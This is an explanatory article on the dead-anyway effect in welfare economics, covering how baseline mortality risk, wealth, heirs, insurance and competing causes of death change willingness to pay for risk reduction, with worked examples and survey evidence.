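# The dead-anyway effect: how the level of mortality risk changes what it is worth to reduce it

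## What is the dead-anyway effect, and how is it derived?

The dead-anyway effect is the tendency of a rational person to pay more for a given reduction in the risk of death when that risk is already high. Money is worth less to someone who will probably not live to spend it, so giving it up is a small sacrifice. Pratt and Zeckhauser (1996), in *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth*, named the effect and argued that public spending should correct for it. Hammitt and Treich (2007), in *Statistical vs. Identified Lives in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, trace it to earlier work by Jones-Lee in 1974. The effect matters in practice because governments use estimates of what people would pay for safety to decide which hazards to spend money on, and those estimates may depend on how much danger the people were already in.

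### Russian roulette

The shortest illustration is in a footnote to Pratt and Zeckhauser's paper. Someone must play Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver but can first pay to remove one bullet. Going from four bullets to three lowers the chance of death by one-sixth, and so does going from one to none. Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, credited the puzzle to Zeckhauser and reported, without figures, that most people feel they would pay much more to go from one to none. They took this as a sign that people exaggerate the difference between a high probability and certainty. Pratt and Zeckhauser hold that a rational player should pay more to go from four to three, because with three bullets left she is dead anyway half the time, and money is worth less to her if she dies.

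The arithmetic is simplest for a player with no heirs, to whom money is worth nothing once she is dead. Let w be her wealth and u(w) her utility (economists' measure of how much a person values an outcome) if she lives, and set the utility of death at zero. With four bullets she survives two times in six; with three, three times in six. The most she would pay, m, is the sum that makes buying and not buying equally good:

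(3/6) u(w − m) = (2/6) u(w), so u(w − m) = (2/3) u(w)

With one bullet she survives five times in six, and after the purchase she is safe:

u(w − m) = (5/6) u(w)

So she will give up a third of the utility of being alive in the four-bullet case and only a sixth in the one-bullet case. If her utility is proportional to her wealth, she will pay those same fractions of what she owns. The amounts differ because removing one of four bullets makes her 50% more likely to live, while removing a lone bullet makes her only 20% more likely to live. The difference disappears if she would rather be alive and penniless than keep her money and take a one-in-six chance of death, because she then pays everything she owns in both cases.

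The economist Steve Landsburg reached the same result without a utility function in *Another Rationality Test* (2011), a post on his blog, The Big Questions. He compared removing one bullet of four with removing both bullets of two, again for a player with no heirs. Two bullets in six chambers are the same gamble as one bullet in three. Suppose a coin toss first decides whether an executioner shoots the player or she plays with the three-chamber gun. The toss should not change what she would pay to remove the bullet, because if the executioner shoots her, she is dead whatever she paid. The coin and the three-chamber gun together are the same gamble as the four-bullet revolver, because three of the revolver's bullets cannot be removed and kill her half the time, and the other half of the time she faces three chambers with one removable bullet among them. Removing one bullet of four is therefore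 worth exactly as much as removing both of two, which is plainly worth more than removing a lone bullet. Landsburg admitted that he had failed his own test.

One reader challenged the argument by supposing that the player goes free on heads. That gamble is the same as one bullet in six chambers, and the reader argued that, by the same logic, the price should again stay the same. Landsburg answered that it does not, because a player who goes free would rather go free rich than poor. His answer isolates the effect, because the purchase cuts the chance of death by one-sixth in both versions. The versions differ only in whether the player survives on heads and so bears the cost of the payment. Several readers who insisted that removing one bullet should be worth half as much as removing two had halved the benefit of the purchase but not its cost.

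### Statistical and identified lives

Economists value a reduction in risk by willingness to pay (WTP), the most a person would give up for it. For small reductions in mortality risk, they express this as a rate, the value per statistical life (VSL), which is WTP divided by the reduction in risk. Resources for the Future's *Rethinking the Value of a Statistical Life* explains the term with an example in which 10,000 people each get a 1-in-10,000 cut in their risk of dying, which adds up to one statistical life. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now puts the VSL at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, or $1,420 from each of the 10,000 people.

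The term "statistical life" goes back to a 1968 essay by the economist Thomas Schelling, "The Life You Save May Be Your Own". According to Banzhaf (2014), in *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life*, Schelling asked about the value of reducing risks rather than the value of lives, hoping to avoid the moral problems of pricing a life. The same essay contains the contrast between identified and statistical lives that Pratt and Zeckhauser set out to explain. Schelling wrote that if a six-year-old girl, an identified life, needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will keep her alive until Christmas, many strangers will mail small donations. But if the lack of a sales tax lets the hospitals of Massachusetts decline, and a few more patients die than otherwise would, hardly anyone will give money to save these statistical lives.

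Pratt and Zeckhauser use "identified" loosely, for small groups of people known to be at high risk. This lets them describe the contrast by the number of people at risk, the level of risk, and how much the money reduces it. The girl's operation replaces certain death with some chance of survival. A guardrail on a dangerous bend may lower the risk of death by one in a million for each of a million passers-by, which saves one life on average.

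The public's preference has obvious explanations: a named child is vivid, people overvalue the step to complete safety, and concentrated groups lobby better than scattered ones. Pratt and Zeckhauser accept these explanations but set them aside to ask whether perfectly rational people, each paying only for their own survival, would still pay a different total when the same expected number of deaths falls on fewer of them. They therefore consider what the girl herself would pay, not what the strangers at the post office would give.

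### The model

Each person in the model has one utility function, u(w), for being alive with wealth w and another, v(w), for having died and left w behind. Any concern for heirs is included in v(w). The marginal utilities, u' and v', are the utility that one more dollar adds in life and in death. People choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. They are risk averse, meaning each additional dollar adds less utility than the one before, and they prefer living to dying.

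The effect depends on one further assumption, that a dollar is worth more to a person if they live than if they die (u' > v'). Pratt and Zeckhauser consider this the usual case. A person may have no heirs, or none in need, or may care more about the family's spending while alive to share in it.

Their other assumptions clear away complications:

- Everyone starts with the same wealth.
- Nobody places a value on anyone else's survival.
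- The treatment costs money and nothing else (no pain, for instance), and the life it saves has the same length and quality in every case.
- Nobody can insure against turning out to be at high risk, or promise to pay for treatment out of their estate. People pay from current wealth, once they know their risk.

Breyer and Felder (2005), in *Mortality Risk and the Value of a Statistical Life*, later relaxed the assumption about insurance.

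Write p for the baseline risk, the probability of death before anyone does anything about it, and r for the reduction on offer. The most the person would pay, m, solves

(p − r) v(w − m) + (1 − p + r) u(w − m) = p v(w) + (1 − p) u(w)

The left side is expected utility after paying m to reduce the risk of death by r, and the right side is expected utility without the purchase.

The dead-anyway effect follows from this equation for a cut in risk of any size. If p rises slightly while r and m stay the same, both sides fall because death is more likely. The right side falls in proportion to u(w) − v(w), the gap between living and dying with full wealth, and the left side falls in proportion to the same gap at wealth w − m. Because a dollar is worth more alive than dead, the gap is wider at w than at w − m, so the right side falls faster. Buying the cut at the old price is now better than not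 buying it, and m has to rise to make the two sides equal again.

For small reductions there is a compact formula. A tiny purchase moves probability r from death to life, which adds r(u − v) to expected utility. It also costs m dollars, and each of them would have been worth p v' + (1 − p) u' on average over the two outcomes. This average is the expected marginal utility of wealth. Setting the gain equal to the loss and dividing gives

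VSL = m / r = (u − v) / (p v' + (1 − p) u')

Hammitt and Treich write the same expression with p as the chance of survival, so their signs run the other way. The numerator does not contain p at all. The denominator is an average of u' and v', and as p rises the weight shifts toward v', the smaller of the two. The denominator shrinks and VSL goes up. In calculus terms, the slope of VSL with respect to p is

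(u − v)(u' − v') / (p v' + (1 − p) u')²

which is positive exactly when u' > v'. People in greater danger do not value survival any more than others do, on this account. They value money less.

Pratt and Zeckhauser work through an example with v = ln w, u = 10 + 5 ln w and wealth of 50 units. A person facing a 0.25 chance of death has an expected utility of about 23.15. Reducing the risk to 0.1875 and taking away 15.7 units of wealth leaves expected utility unchanged, so the most this person would pay for the 0.0625 reduction is 15.7, nearly a third of their wealth. The payment equation gives different amounts for the same reduction at other starting risks. The person would pay 13.7 to go from 0.0625 to zero, and 31.1 to go from 0.9 to 0.8375.

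The marginal formula gives a VSL of about 259 at a baseline risk of 0.01, 321 at 0.25, 427 at 0.5 and 916 at 0.9. These figures can exceed the 50 available to spend because the VSL is a rate, like a speed in miles per hour on a trip of one minute. Almost all of the increase comes at high risks. Between no risk and a risk of 0.01 the VSL rises by less than one percent, and at the 1-in-10,000 scale of much regulation the change is far too small to measure.

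Other utility functions would not alter this much. As long as a dollar left behind is worth at least nothing, a baseline risk of p can raise VSL by a factor of at most 1/(1 − p), which for a one percent risk means about one percent. A person with no heirs reaches that limit. Breyer and Felder's version for this case is

VSL = u / ((1 − p) u')

so the VSL doubles when the odds of survival are even and is ten times as high when p is 0.9. It has no ceiling as death becomes certain. In Pratt and Zeckhauser's example a dollar in death is worth a fifth of a dollar in life, and VSL can therefore never go above five times its starting value. Breyer and Felder also point out that the result for people without heirs or insurance does not require risk aversion.

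### The high-payment effect

At the rate of 321 for a baseline risk of 0.25, a cut of 0.0625 would be worth 20. The person in the example pays only 15.7, because each unit paid leaves them poorer and less willing to pay the next. The same happens when a few people carry a risk that many could have shared. Each has to make a large payment, which leaves them poorer, so the total they are willing to pay falls. Pratt and Zeckhauser call this the high-payment effect. They suggest that a community near a toxic waste dump might pay $1 million to eliminate a tenth of an expected death. A typical individual who faced that one-in-ten risk alone would be unlikely to spend that much.

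Concentrating a risk thus pushes total willingness to pay up, because the people at risk care less about money, and down, because they run short of it. To see which push is stronger, Pratt and Zeckhauser took a population of 100 with the utility functions and wealth of the earlier example, and a hazard that kills one person on average. At one extreme a single person bears the whole hazard and is certain to die. At the other all 100 face a risk of 0.01. Some measure then removes a quarter, a sixth or a tenth of the risk. Solving the payment equation gives these totals:

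| Share of the risk removed | Total WTP if one person bears it | Total WTP if all 100 share it |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 48 | 64 |
| A sixth | 46 | 43 |
| A tenth | 42 | 26 |

When the measure removes a tenth of the risk, the dead-anyway effect dominates throughout, so total willingness to pay falls as more people share the hazard. When it removes a quarter, the high-payment effect dominates throughout and the total rises. When it removes a sixth, the total rises to a peak of about 48, when 1.37 percent of the population bears the risk, and then falls.

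The result depends on the doomed person having only 50 to spend. This person pays 42 for a one-in-ten chance of living, so for a one-in-four chance they can add at most 8, and they add 6. The hundred people who share the hazard each pay less than one unit, far below their limit, so their total grows almost in proportion to the cut in risk. When the measure removes a quarter of the risk, they pay 64 between them, more than the doomed person has. Pratt and Zeckhauser note that small cuts and high initial risks favour the dead-anyway effect.

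Hammitt and Treich find the same two opposing effects in an example with different numbers. In it, 50 people will die, but a project can save 20 of them. Each person has wealth of 1, money has no value to the dead, and utility is the square root of wealth. If only the 50 are at risk, they are certain to die without the project, so they will pay everything they have, 50 in total. If 60 people are at risk, the total rises to about 53, and if 100 are at risk, it falls to 49. If utility is instead proportional to wealth, the high-payment effect disappears, and concentrating the risk on fewer people always raises the total.

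They also show that if everyone has the same baseline risk and people differ only in how much a project would help them, finding out who will benefit most lowers total willingness to pay. Someone who has bought one cut in risk is both safer and poorer, and for both reasons will pay less for a second cut of the same size. Total willingness to pay is therefore lower for large benefits to a few people than for small benefits to many. In this model, any premium for saving Schelling's girl comes from her being close to death, not from her being identifiable.

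The high-payment effect limits the total a group will pay when few people carry the risk, but it never makes a person pay less for the same reduction because their own risk is higher. In Pratt and Zeckhauser's model, where a dollar is worth more in life than in death, willingness to pay for a given reduction always rises with baseline risk. The opposite can happen if a dollar is worth more in death than in life, or if there is a second possible cause of death that the payment doesn't affect. Breyer and Felder show that the first condition can hold when a person's heirs would lose income on that person's death.

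## When does the effect hold, and should public spending follow it?

### Choosing before the risks are known

A person in great danger gives up little by spending freely on safety, but a government that spends on the same scale uses money from taxpayers, most of whom will survive and could have used it themselves. Pratt and Zeckhauser conclude that public spending should not follow unadjusted willingness to pay. They ask what spending people would agree to before they knew how rich they would be or how much danger they would face, a test they borrow from the philosopher John Rawls.

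In their set-up, identical people await a lottery that will give each of them a level of wealth, a level of risk and some means of reducing it. They decide in advance how much to spend on a person in each position, and everyone pays the same tax to cover the average cost. An extra dollar spent on people in one position removes some risk, and each unit of risk removed is worth u − v, the gap between living and dying at their level of wealth. The dollar comes from everybody, so its cost is the expected marginal utility of wealth averaged over all the positions the lottery might assign. Under the best plan the two are equal in every position:

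(risk removed by the last dollar) × (u − v) = average expected marginal utility of wealth

The right side is the same for everyone. If wealth is equal, u − v is also the same, so the last dollar must remove the same amount of risk wherever it is spent. People choosing in advance would therefore want the money to save as many lives as possible, with no extra priority for those in the greatest danger. This is true even if someone else has set the budget too high or too low.

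Willingness to pay can still guide public spending if it is corrected for differences in the expected marginal utility of wealth. VSL is u − v divided by the payer's own expected marginal utility of wealth, so multiplying VSL by that quantity recovers u − v. In the logarithmic example, VSL is 259 at a risk of 0.01 and 427 at a risk of 0.5. The expected marginal utilities are 0.0992 and 0.06, so both products are about 25.6. Dividing by the population's average expected marginal utility converts this product back into money. If half the population faces each risk, the average is 0.0796 and the corrected VSL is 322 for everyone. An agency that used the uncorrected values would pay up to 427 to save a statistical life in the high-risk group but only up to 259 in the low-risk group. Moving 427 from the high-risk group to the low-risk group would then save about 1.65 lives instead of one. If everyone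 faces the same risk, the correction changes nothing.

Differences in wealth complicate the rule. Pratt and Zeckhauser hold that people choosing in advance would spend somewhat more to protect richer people's lives, because money makes life more enjoyable and the rich therefore lose more by dying. Uncorrected willingness to pay exaggerates this difference, since the rich also part with money more easily. In the example, at a risk of 0.01, someone with 100 units of wealth has a VSL 2.2 times that of someone with 50, but only 1.11 times after the correction. Pratt and Zeckhauser treat quality of life similarly. If people at high risk are also in poor health, and would pay less because the life they are saving is worse, the correction leaves that difference in place.

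In practice, nobody can observe marginal utility, as Hammitt and Treich point out. Where wealth is equal, an agency can avoid this problem by ranking projects on lives saved per dollar. It is also hard to keep to the agreement, because once someone is ill, patient and doctor both have reason to spend more than was agreed. In a California case that Pratt and Zeckhauser mention, a health maintenance organization refused a bone marrow transplant to a woman with advanced breast cancer, and her heirs sued and recovered $89 million.

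People might also reject the rule altogether. Pratt and Zeckhauser assume that someone with an equal chance of being either of two people does not care whether one of them bears a risk of 2p or both bear p. In *Willingness to Pay for Environmental Health Risk Reductions*, a white paper for the US Environmental Protection Agency, Dockins, Maguire and Simon (2006) cite Ramsberg's objection that people might also want risk to be distributed fairly. Anyone who did could rationally accept saving fewer lives in order to better protect those in most danger.

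The correction makes up for missing markets. Pratt and Zeckhauser state a theorem for a world with complete and fair contingent claims markets, where people can trade payments that depend on any outcome, at prices equal to the expected payout. If people start with identical prospects, their total willingness to pay for a given reduction in risk does not depend on how risk and wealth are distributed. Before learning their risk, people could insure against a high one. They could also trade money they would have if they died for money they would have if they lived. They would keep trading until a dollar was worth the same to them in every outcome, so raw and corrected willingness to pay would agree.

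### Insurance, heirs and earnings

Real markets offer part of this, through life insurance and through annuities, which pay only while the buyer is alive. Breyer and Felder examine how far these two products change the dead-anyway effect. In their version of perfect insurance, prices are fair given the buyer's own risk, but nobody can insure against being a high-risk person. Willingness to pay can therefore still vary with risk, unlike under Pratt and Zeckhauser's theorem.

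They also split a person's resources into wealth that heirs could inherit, w, and income that stops at death, h, such as future earnings or a pension. The dead-anyway effect is plainest for someone with no heirs and no access to insurance, as in Russian roulette.

If the same person can buy fair annuities, they put all their wealth into one and, if they survive, have

c = h + w / (1 − p)

to spend. A dollar placed in the annuity pays 1/(1 − p) dollars with probability 1 − p, so its expected value to the buyer is u'(c), and the chance of dying before spending it no longer matters. The dead-anyway effect has gone. Willingness to pay nevertheless rises with risk for a different reason. When fewer buyers survive, each survivor receives a larger payment, and a person who expects to be richer if alive gives up money more readily. Breyer and Felder's formula for this case is

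VSL = u(c) / u'(c) − w / (1 − p)

where the last term allows for annuities becoming more expensive as people become safer. This income effect requires risk aversion. If utility is proportional to spending, the formula reduces to h, and VSL is the same at every level of risk. If utility is the square root of spending and there are no earnings, VSL is w/(1 − p), which still doubles as p goes from zero to a half.

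Heirs can reverse the result. Someone without insurance leaves only w if they die but has w + h if they live. At equal wealth a dollar may be worth more in life than in death, but here wealth is lower in death. If the family would be poor enough without the earnings, a dollar is worth more to the person in death, and greater danger makes them more reluctant to spend on safety. Breyer and Felder call this the constrained-bequest effect, a name Zeckhauser suggested, because it comes from being unable to leave heirs as much as one wants.

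With Pratt and Zeckhauser's utility functions, an extra dollar is worth 5/(w + h) in life and 1/w in death, so it is worth more in death when future earnings, h, are more than four times wealth, w. Young parents with small savings and decades of work ahead could easily exceed that ratio, while a retired person living on savings would not. The multiple of four comes from the example's assumption that a dollar is worth five times as much in life as in death at equal wealth. If it were worth only twice as much, a dollar would be worth more in death once earnings exceeded wealth.

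A person with heirs and perfect insurance moves money between life and death until a dollar is worth the same in both. Whether VSL rises or falls with risk then depends on which product they buy. Higher risk makes annuities cheaper, which leaves an annuity buyer richer and willing to pay more for safety. It makes life insurance more expensive, which leaves a life insurance buyer poorer and willing to pay less. In the example the dividing line is again at earnings of four times wealth. With wealth of 50, Breyer and Felder's formulas give these values for a person with heirs:

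| Earnings lost at death | Insurance | VSL at p = 0.01 | VSL at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 259 | 427 |
| None | Perfect | 235 | 455 |
| 300 | None | 2,467 | 2,064 |
| 300 | Perfect | 2,471 | 2,340 |

Pratt and Zeckhauser acknowledged in a footnote that a dollar might be worth more in death than in life, and that the purchase of life insurance may be evidence of this. They added that tax breaks on some policies could lead people to buy more insurance than they need, which would make a dollar worth more in life again, as is usually assumed.

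The rule for public spending still holds when the effect reverses. In the third row of the table, multiplying each VSL by the person's expected marginal utility of wealth gives 35.4 at both levels of risk. But the correction now raises the VSLs of people in greater danger, whereas before it lowered them. An agency that simply marked down the willingness to pay of high-risk groups could therefore make the error worse.

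### What surveys have found

Theory therefore leaves open which way raw willingness to pay misleads, and the evidence does not settle it. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Economic Value of Risk Changes*, Smith and Desvousges (1987) told respondents how large certain risks from hazardous waste were and asked what they would pay to change them. In most cases, respondents bid more for a given change when the starting risk was smaller. Breyer and Felder note that the constrained-bequest effect could produce this pattern, but do not claim that it did. Testing this would require comparing respondents by their heirs, earnings and insurance. The constrained-bequest effect is also very small at starting risks of 1 percent or less. In the example with earnings of 300 and no insurance, VSL falls by only 0.4 percent as the risk rises from zero to 0.01. A marked difference between bids at such low risks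 would need another explanation, perhaps the extra value people place on eliminating a risk.

Horowitz and Carson (1993), in *Baseline Risk and Preference for Reductions in Risk-to-Life*, found the opposite pattern. Because risk figures supplied by researchers might conflict with what people already believed, they asked members of two parent-teacher associations to rank eight hazards, such as radon and car exhaust, by how deadly they thought each was, and then by where the government should spend $50 million a year. In both groups, with 68 and 104 complete answers, people preferred to spend on the hazards they considered more deadly, even after the researchers allowed for how many deaths respondents thought the money could prevent. Because the $50 million was not the respondents' own, the answers are weak evidence on whether danger makes people care less about their money. They are more relevant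 to the spending rule, and suggest that some people want to give priority to larger risks for other reasons.

Breyer and Grabka (2001), in *Is There a "Dead-Anyway" Effect in Willingness to Pay for Risk Reduction?*, tested the mechanism behind the effect. They used German and Australian survey data to examine how wealth, life satisfaction and exposure to the risk of dying were related, and found no support for the effect. According to Breyer and Felder, the risk measures included age and recent time in hospital, and neither had a significant effect on the marginal utility of wealth.

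I would be cautious about this null result.

The theory requires only that people may not live to spend their money, not that money matters less to them while they are alive. A question about present satisfaction may not measure this. Illness can also create new needs for money. *Income–well-being gradient in sickness and health*, which compares sick and healthy years for the same people in German panel data, finds that an extra unit of income adds more to well-being in the sick years. Among people who have recently been in hospital, this increase in the value of income could hide a dead-anyway effect.

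The most favourable evidence comes from wages. Dockins and colleagues describe a 2003 study by Smith and Evans, who estimated how much extra pay workers required for dangerous jobs and whether this varied with their general risk of dying. Workers may know things about their health that researchers do not, so Smith and Evans used deaths after the survey as a sign of that knowledge. Their results generally supported the effect but gave no reliable estimate of its size. Dockins and colleagues concluded that the evidence as a whole was only suggestive.

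More recent surveys have varied the chance of surviving cancer. Alberini, Rheinberger and Ščasný (2023), in *All Cancers Are not Created Equal*, asked Czech adults aged 45 to 60 whether they would pay stated sums to reduce their risk of getting cancer, which all were told to assume was 25 in 1,000 over five years. They told 468 respondents that 60 percent of patients survive for five years and another 550 that 75 percent do. The first group valued avoiding a case of cancer at about €400,000 and the second at €229,000. The ratio of these values is close to the ratio of the two death rates, and a single VSL of €4.12 million fits both groups. The European Chemicals Agency's *Determinants of willingness-to-pay for cancer risk avoidance* (2019), from the same research project, likewise found that the baseline survival rate had no significant effect on VSL.

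These surveys show that people take survival prospects into account, but they do not test the dead-anyway effect. The risk of dying of cancer was about 5 in 10,000 a year in one group and 3 in 10,000 in the other. Even for people without heirs, the effect would change VSL by about €850 between those two levels, and the estimate has a standard error of €762,000. Alberini and colleagues restricted the age range partly to avoid having to separate the effect of higher baseline risk from that of shorter life expectancy. A real test would need people facing risks of perhaps a quarter or more, and data on what they own, what they would lose by dying and whom they would leave behind.

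### Learning who is at risk

Raw willingness to pay also changes with what people know about their own risk, even when the risks stay the same. Hammitt and Treich begin from a puzzle John Broome posed in 1978. A project will kill one member of a population. While nobody knows who it will be, everyone might accept moderate compensation for the small added risk. If the victim is known, that person may refuse any sum, and the project then fails a test it would otherwise have passed.

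Their two-person version shows the same thing without certain death. Suppose each person has wealth of 50, no heirs, a 0.9 chance of survival and utility proportional to wealth. A project gives each of them 7 but adds an average of 0.1 to their risk of death. If they know only the average, each needs 6.25 in compensation, and the project passes. If they learn that one of them bears an added risk of 0.2 and the other none, the first needs 14.3 and the second nothing. The average needed is then 7.1, so the project fails. Yet it raises average expected utility by the same amount in both cases. Weighting each person's compensation by their marginal utility of wealth removes the discrepancy, because the weighted average is 5 with or without the information.

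For projects that reduce risk, information can raise or lower total willingness to pay, depending on what people learn. Finding out who will benefit most lowers it when everyone starts at the same risk, but finding out who is in most danger usually raises it when everyone will get the same reduction. If utility is proportional to wealth, learning who is in most danger always raises the total. With square-root utility and no heirs, it does so as long as everyone's chance of survival is more than half the size of the reduction on offer. People with a lower chance than that would already pay at least eight-ninths of their wealth, so their willingness to pay can't rise much further.

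Hammitt and Treich point out that these shifts give anyone with information about individual risks a reason to release or withhold it, depending on the decision they want. Counting the lives a project would save avoids this problem, because the expected number of deaths does not depend on whether people know who is most at risk.

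## Does a second possible cause of death raise or lower the value of removing the first?

A patient with advanced cancer has less reason than a healthy driver to buy a safer car, because she may die of the cancer even if the car saves her in a crash. This competing-risk effect lowers what she will pay for the car. But she is also less likely to live to spend her money on other things, so she is more willing to spend it on safety. This dead-anyway effect raises what she will pay.

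Eeckhoudt and Hammitt (2001), in *Background Risks and the Value of a Statistical Life*, found that under reasonable assumptions a background risk of death, which a person carries whatever she decides about the risk in question, on balance lowers the value of a statistical life (VSL). A background risk to wealth lowers it too. They assumed that people are risk averse and prudent, both about their own wealth and about what they leave to heirs. (A prudent person values an extra dollar more when she is unsure how much she will have.) Large background risks can lower VSL substantially. Small ones hardly change it, so Eeckhoudt and Hammitt think that ignoring them does little harm in most applications.

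### Independent causes

The mortality half of this result follows from the model already in use. Let p be the risk that the person can pay to reduce and q the chance that an independent cause would kill her. She survives both with probability s = (1 − p)(1 − q). Cutting p by a small amount r raises s by only r(1 − q), because the other cause would still kill a fraction q of the people the cut might save. Setting the gain equal to the cost, as in the single-risk case, gives

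WTP / r = (1 − q)(u − v) / (s u' + (1 − s) v')

A higher competing risk, q, reduces the factor 1 − q in the numerator, which is the competing-risk effect. It also lowers s in the denominator, which shifts weight from u' to v'. This shift is the dead-anyway effect.

When money is worthless after death, v' is zero and the denominator is (1 − p)(1 − q)u'. The factor 1 − q then cancels:

WTP / r = (u − v) / ((1 − p) u')

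The two effects offset each other exactly, so the competing risk does not change what she will pay. In Landsburg's coin toss, for example, execution is an independent competing risk of one-half.

If money left to heirs has any value, the offset is incomplete. Dividing the numerator and denominator by 1 − q leaves u − v on top and

(1 − p) u' + [1/(1 − q) − (1 − p)] v'

underneath. Only the last term contains q, and it grows as q rises, so willingness to pay falls. A dollar left behind need not be worth as much as a dollar in life for this to happen. It only has to be worth something.

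With the logarithmic utility functions and p = 0.01, VSL is about 259 with no competing risk, 215 when the competing risk q is 0.5, and 92 when q is 0.9. The competing-risk effect alone would have cut it to 129 and 26. A competing risk of 0.01 lowers VSL by only 0.2 percent, consistent with Eeckhoudt and Hammitt's finding on small risks. In this example, small risks to wealth also have little effect. Staking a tenth of one's wealth on a fair coin toss lowers VSL only from 259 to 256, while staking half lowers it to 190.

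The two results are easy to confuse. A person who faces a single risk of 0.5 has a VSL of 427. A person who faces a risk of 0.01 and an independent competing risk of 0.5 has almost the same chance of dying and cares almost equally little about money, but her VSL for a cut in the smaller risk is 215. Removing one percentage point of that risk raises her chance of survival by half a point, while the same cut raises the first person's by a full point.

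Insurance undoes the cancellation. Suppose the person with no heirs puts all her wealth into one of Breyer and Felder's fair annuities, which remove the dead-anyway effect. Only the income effect can then offset the factor 1 − q. If her utility is proportional to spending, the income effect disappears too, and the value of cutting p is (1 − q)h, where h is her future earnings, so a competing risk of one-half halves that value.

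### Correlated causes

The factor 1 − q also applies only if the two causes are independent. Suppose causes A and B each have a 10 percent chance of striking. Removing A saves a life only when A would have struck and B would not, so survival rises by 10 percentage points minus the chance that both strike. If the correlation between A and B is ρ, that chance is 0.01 + 0.09ρ, and the gain from removing A is 9(1 − ρ) points.

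| Relation between A and B | Gain from removing A alone (points) | Gain from removing both (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Never strike together | 10 | 20 |
| Independent | 9 | 19 |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 4.5 | 14.5 |
| Always strike together | 0 | 10 |

Removing both causes of death raises the chance of survival by more than the sum of the gains from removing each one alone, unless the two causes can never occur together. The difference is the probability that both occur. Someone whom both would have killed survives only if both are removed, so she is not counted in either separate gain.

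Willingness to pay doesn't always follow the same pattern. If the causes are independent, a person with no heirs and utility proportional to wealth will pay 10 percent of her wealth to remove either cause and 19 percent to remove both, slightly less than the sum of the separate amounts. If the causes have a correlation of 0.5, she will pay only 5 percent to remove either and 14.5 percent to remove both, well above the sum. She would have paid 10 percent to remove A if B didn't exist, so B's effects on what she will pay to remove A no longer cancel exactly.

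A competing risk has the opposite effect when the two causes exclude each other, raising the value of removing the first. The other bullets in the revolver are such a risk, since only one chamber comes up. They don't reduce the one-sixth gain in survival from removing a bullet, so nothing offsets the dead-anyway effect. In the logarithmic example, where p is 0.01, an exclusive competing risk of 0.5 raises VSL from 259 to 433, while an independent one of the same size lowers it to 215. Pratt and Zeckhauser's result for roulette and Eeckhoudt and Hammitt's result for background mortality are consistent because the payment buys a different amount of survival in each.

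Correlation between two risks often comes from a shared cause, and it does not reduce the value of preventing that cause. Suppose the correlation of 0.5 arises because a single event, with a probability of 5.3 percent, triggers both A and B, and each also has a separate 5 percent chance of occurring. Preventing the event adds 4.75 points to survival, about 90 percent of the event's probability. Removing A altogether eliminates a 10 percent risk but adds only 4.5 points. If the event were the only source of both, preventing it would add the full 10 points and removing A alone would add nothing. In *Averting Catastrophes*, the economists Martin and Pindyck (2014) treat nuclear and biological terrorism as a single catastrophe that occurs as often as both combined if one policy would prevent both.

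### How people respond to several risks

Removing one cause of death can also change how hard people try to avoid the others. Dow, Philipson and colleagues (1997), in *Health investment complementarities under competing risks*, start from the fact that a person can die only once. Someone who will die of heart disease at 60 gains nothing from postponing a fatal cancer from 70 to 80. People therefore concentrate on the most immediate threats until their risks from different causes are about equal. If a public programme then removes one threat, protection against the rest becomes more worthwhile. In data from the United Nations' Expanded Program on Immunization, they found evidence of this effect between causes of death with no biomedical link. In a later version, *Longevity Complementarities under Competing Risks*, Dow, Philipson and Sala-i-Martin (1999) warned that judging a programme only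 by its target disease may seriously understate its effect.

This argument is compatible with the cancellation result because the two involve different sacrifices. In the cancellation result, a person with no heirs pays the same whatever else threatens her, because she gives up money that she would have spent only if she lived. Much of what she gives up to stay healthy comes earlier, as effort, discomfort or forgone spending this year, and she bears it whether or not something else kills her later. This sacrifice does not shrink as q rises, so the benefit falls by the full factor 1 − q and recovers when a programme removes the competing cause. But Chang, an economist at Indiana University who extended the theory, showed that the spillover is not guaranteed, because if certain conditions fail, some health investments can become substitutes, so that more of one means less of another.

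People also find it hard to divide money among risks when they have to survive all of them. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, worked out the best way to divide it among independent threats to human survival. The chance of surviving them all is the product of the chances of surviving each. If a dollar raises one of those chances from *s* to *s* + *a*, it raises the product by the proportion *a*/*s*, so money should go first to the risk with the highest *a*/*s*. A threat that humanity will probably not survive should therefore get more money than a milder one that responds equally well to spending.

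In one of their examples, the chance of surviving one catastrophe is 4 percent and the chance of surviving a second is 40 percent, so the chance of surviving both is 1.6 percent. Raising the 4 percent to 9 percent increases the chance of surviving both to 3.6 percent. Raising the 40 percent to 80 percent increases it only to 3.2 percent, because there is still a 96 percent chance of not surviving the first catastrophe. The dead-anyway effect plays no part here because the budget is fixed and survival is the only aim.

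In their first experiment, 783 Americans divided an imaginary $100 million among three such risks. They spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the risks with low chances of survival. Elga and colleagues fitted a simple rule of thumb to both the participants' choices and the best possible ones. The weight on how well a risk responds to money was modestly lower for participants than for the best choices (2.39 against 2.98), but the weight on the chance of survival was much lower (0.97 against 3.63). Participants had not simply misread the task as maximizing the sum of the survival chances, because then they should have put all the money on the most responsive risk, and they didn't. The pattern persisted when other versions of the task emphasized survival. Kahneman and Tversky's readers, who felt that removing the last bullet was worth more than removing one of four, also tended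 to undervalue reducing a risk when the chance of survival was low.

### Catastrophes that leave people poorer

In Martin and Pindyck's model, the threat of other catastrophes usually raises what society would pay to avert one. These catastrophes destroy part of everyone's consumption but kill nobody. A second catastrophe lowers willingness to pay because it leaves less consumption for the first to destroy. It also raises willingness to pay because it makes people poorer, so each further loss hurts them more. Which effect is larger depends on risk aversion, measured by η. Utility is proportional to consumption at η = 0 and logarithmic at η = 1.

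A two-period example of theirs shows the first effect on its own. Consumption would be the same in both periods, but a catastrophe will reduce it by 60 percent in the second. Society can avert this by giving up a fixed share of consumption in each period. With η = 0 it would give up 30 percent, but only 20 percent if another, unavoidable catastrophe will also halve consumption in the second period. Repeating the calculation for other values of η gives:

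| Risk aversion (η) | WTP with no other catastrophe | WTP with the other catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 20% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% |
| 2 | 43% | 50% |

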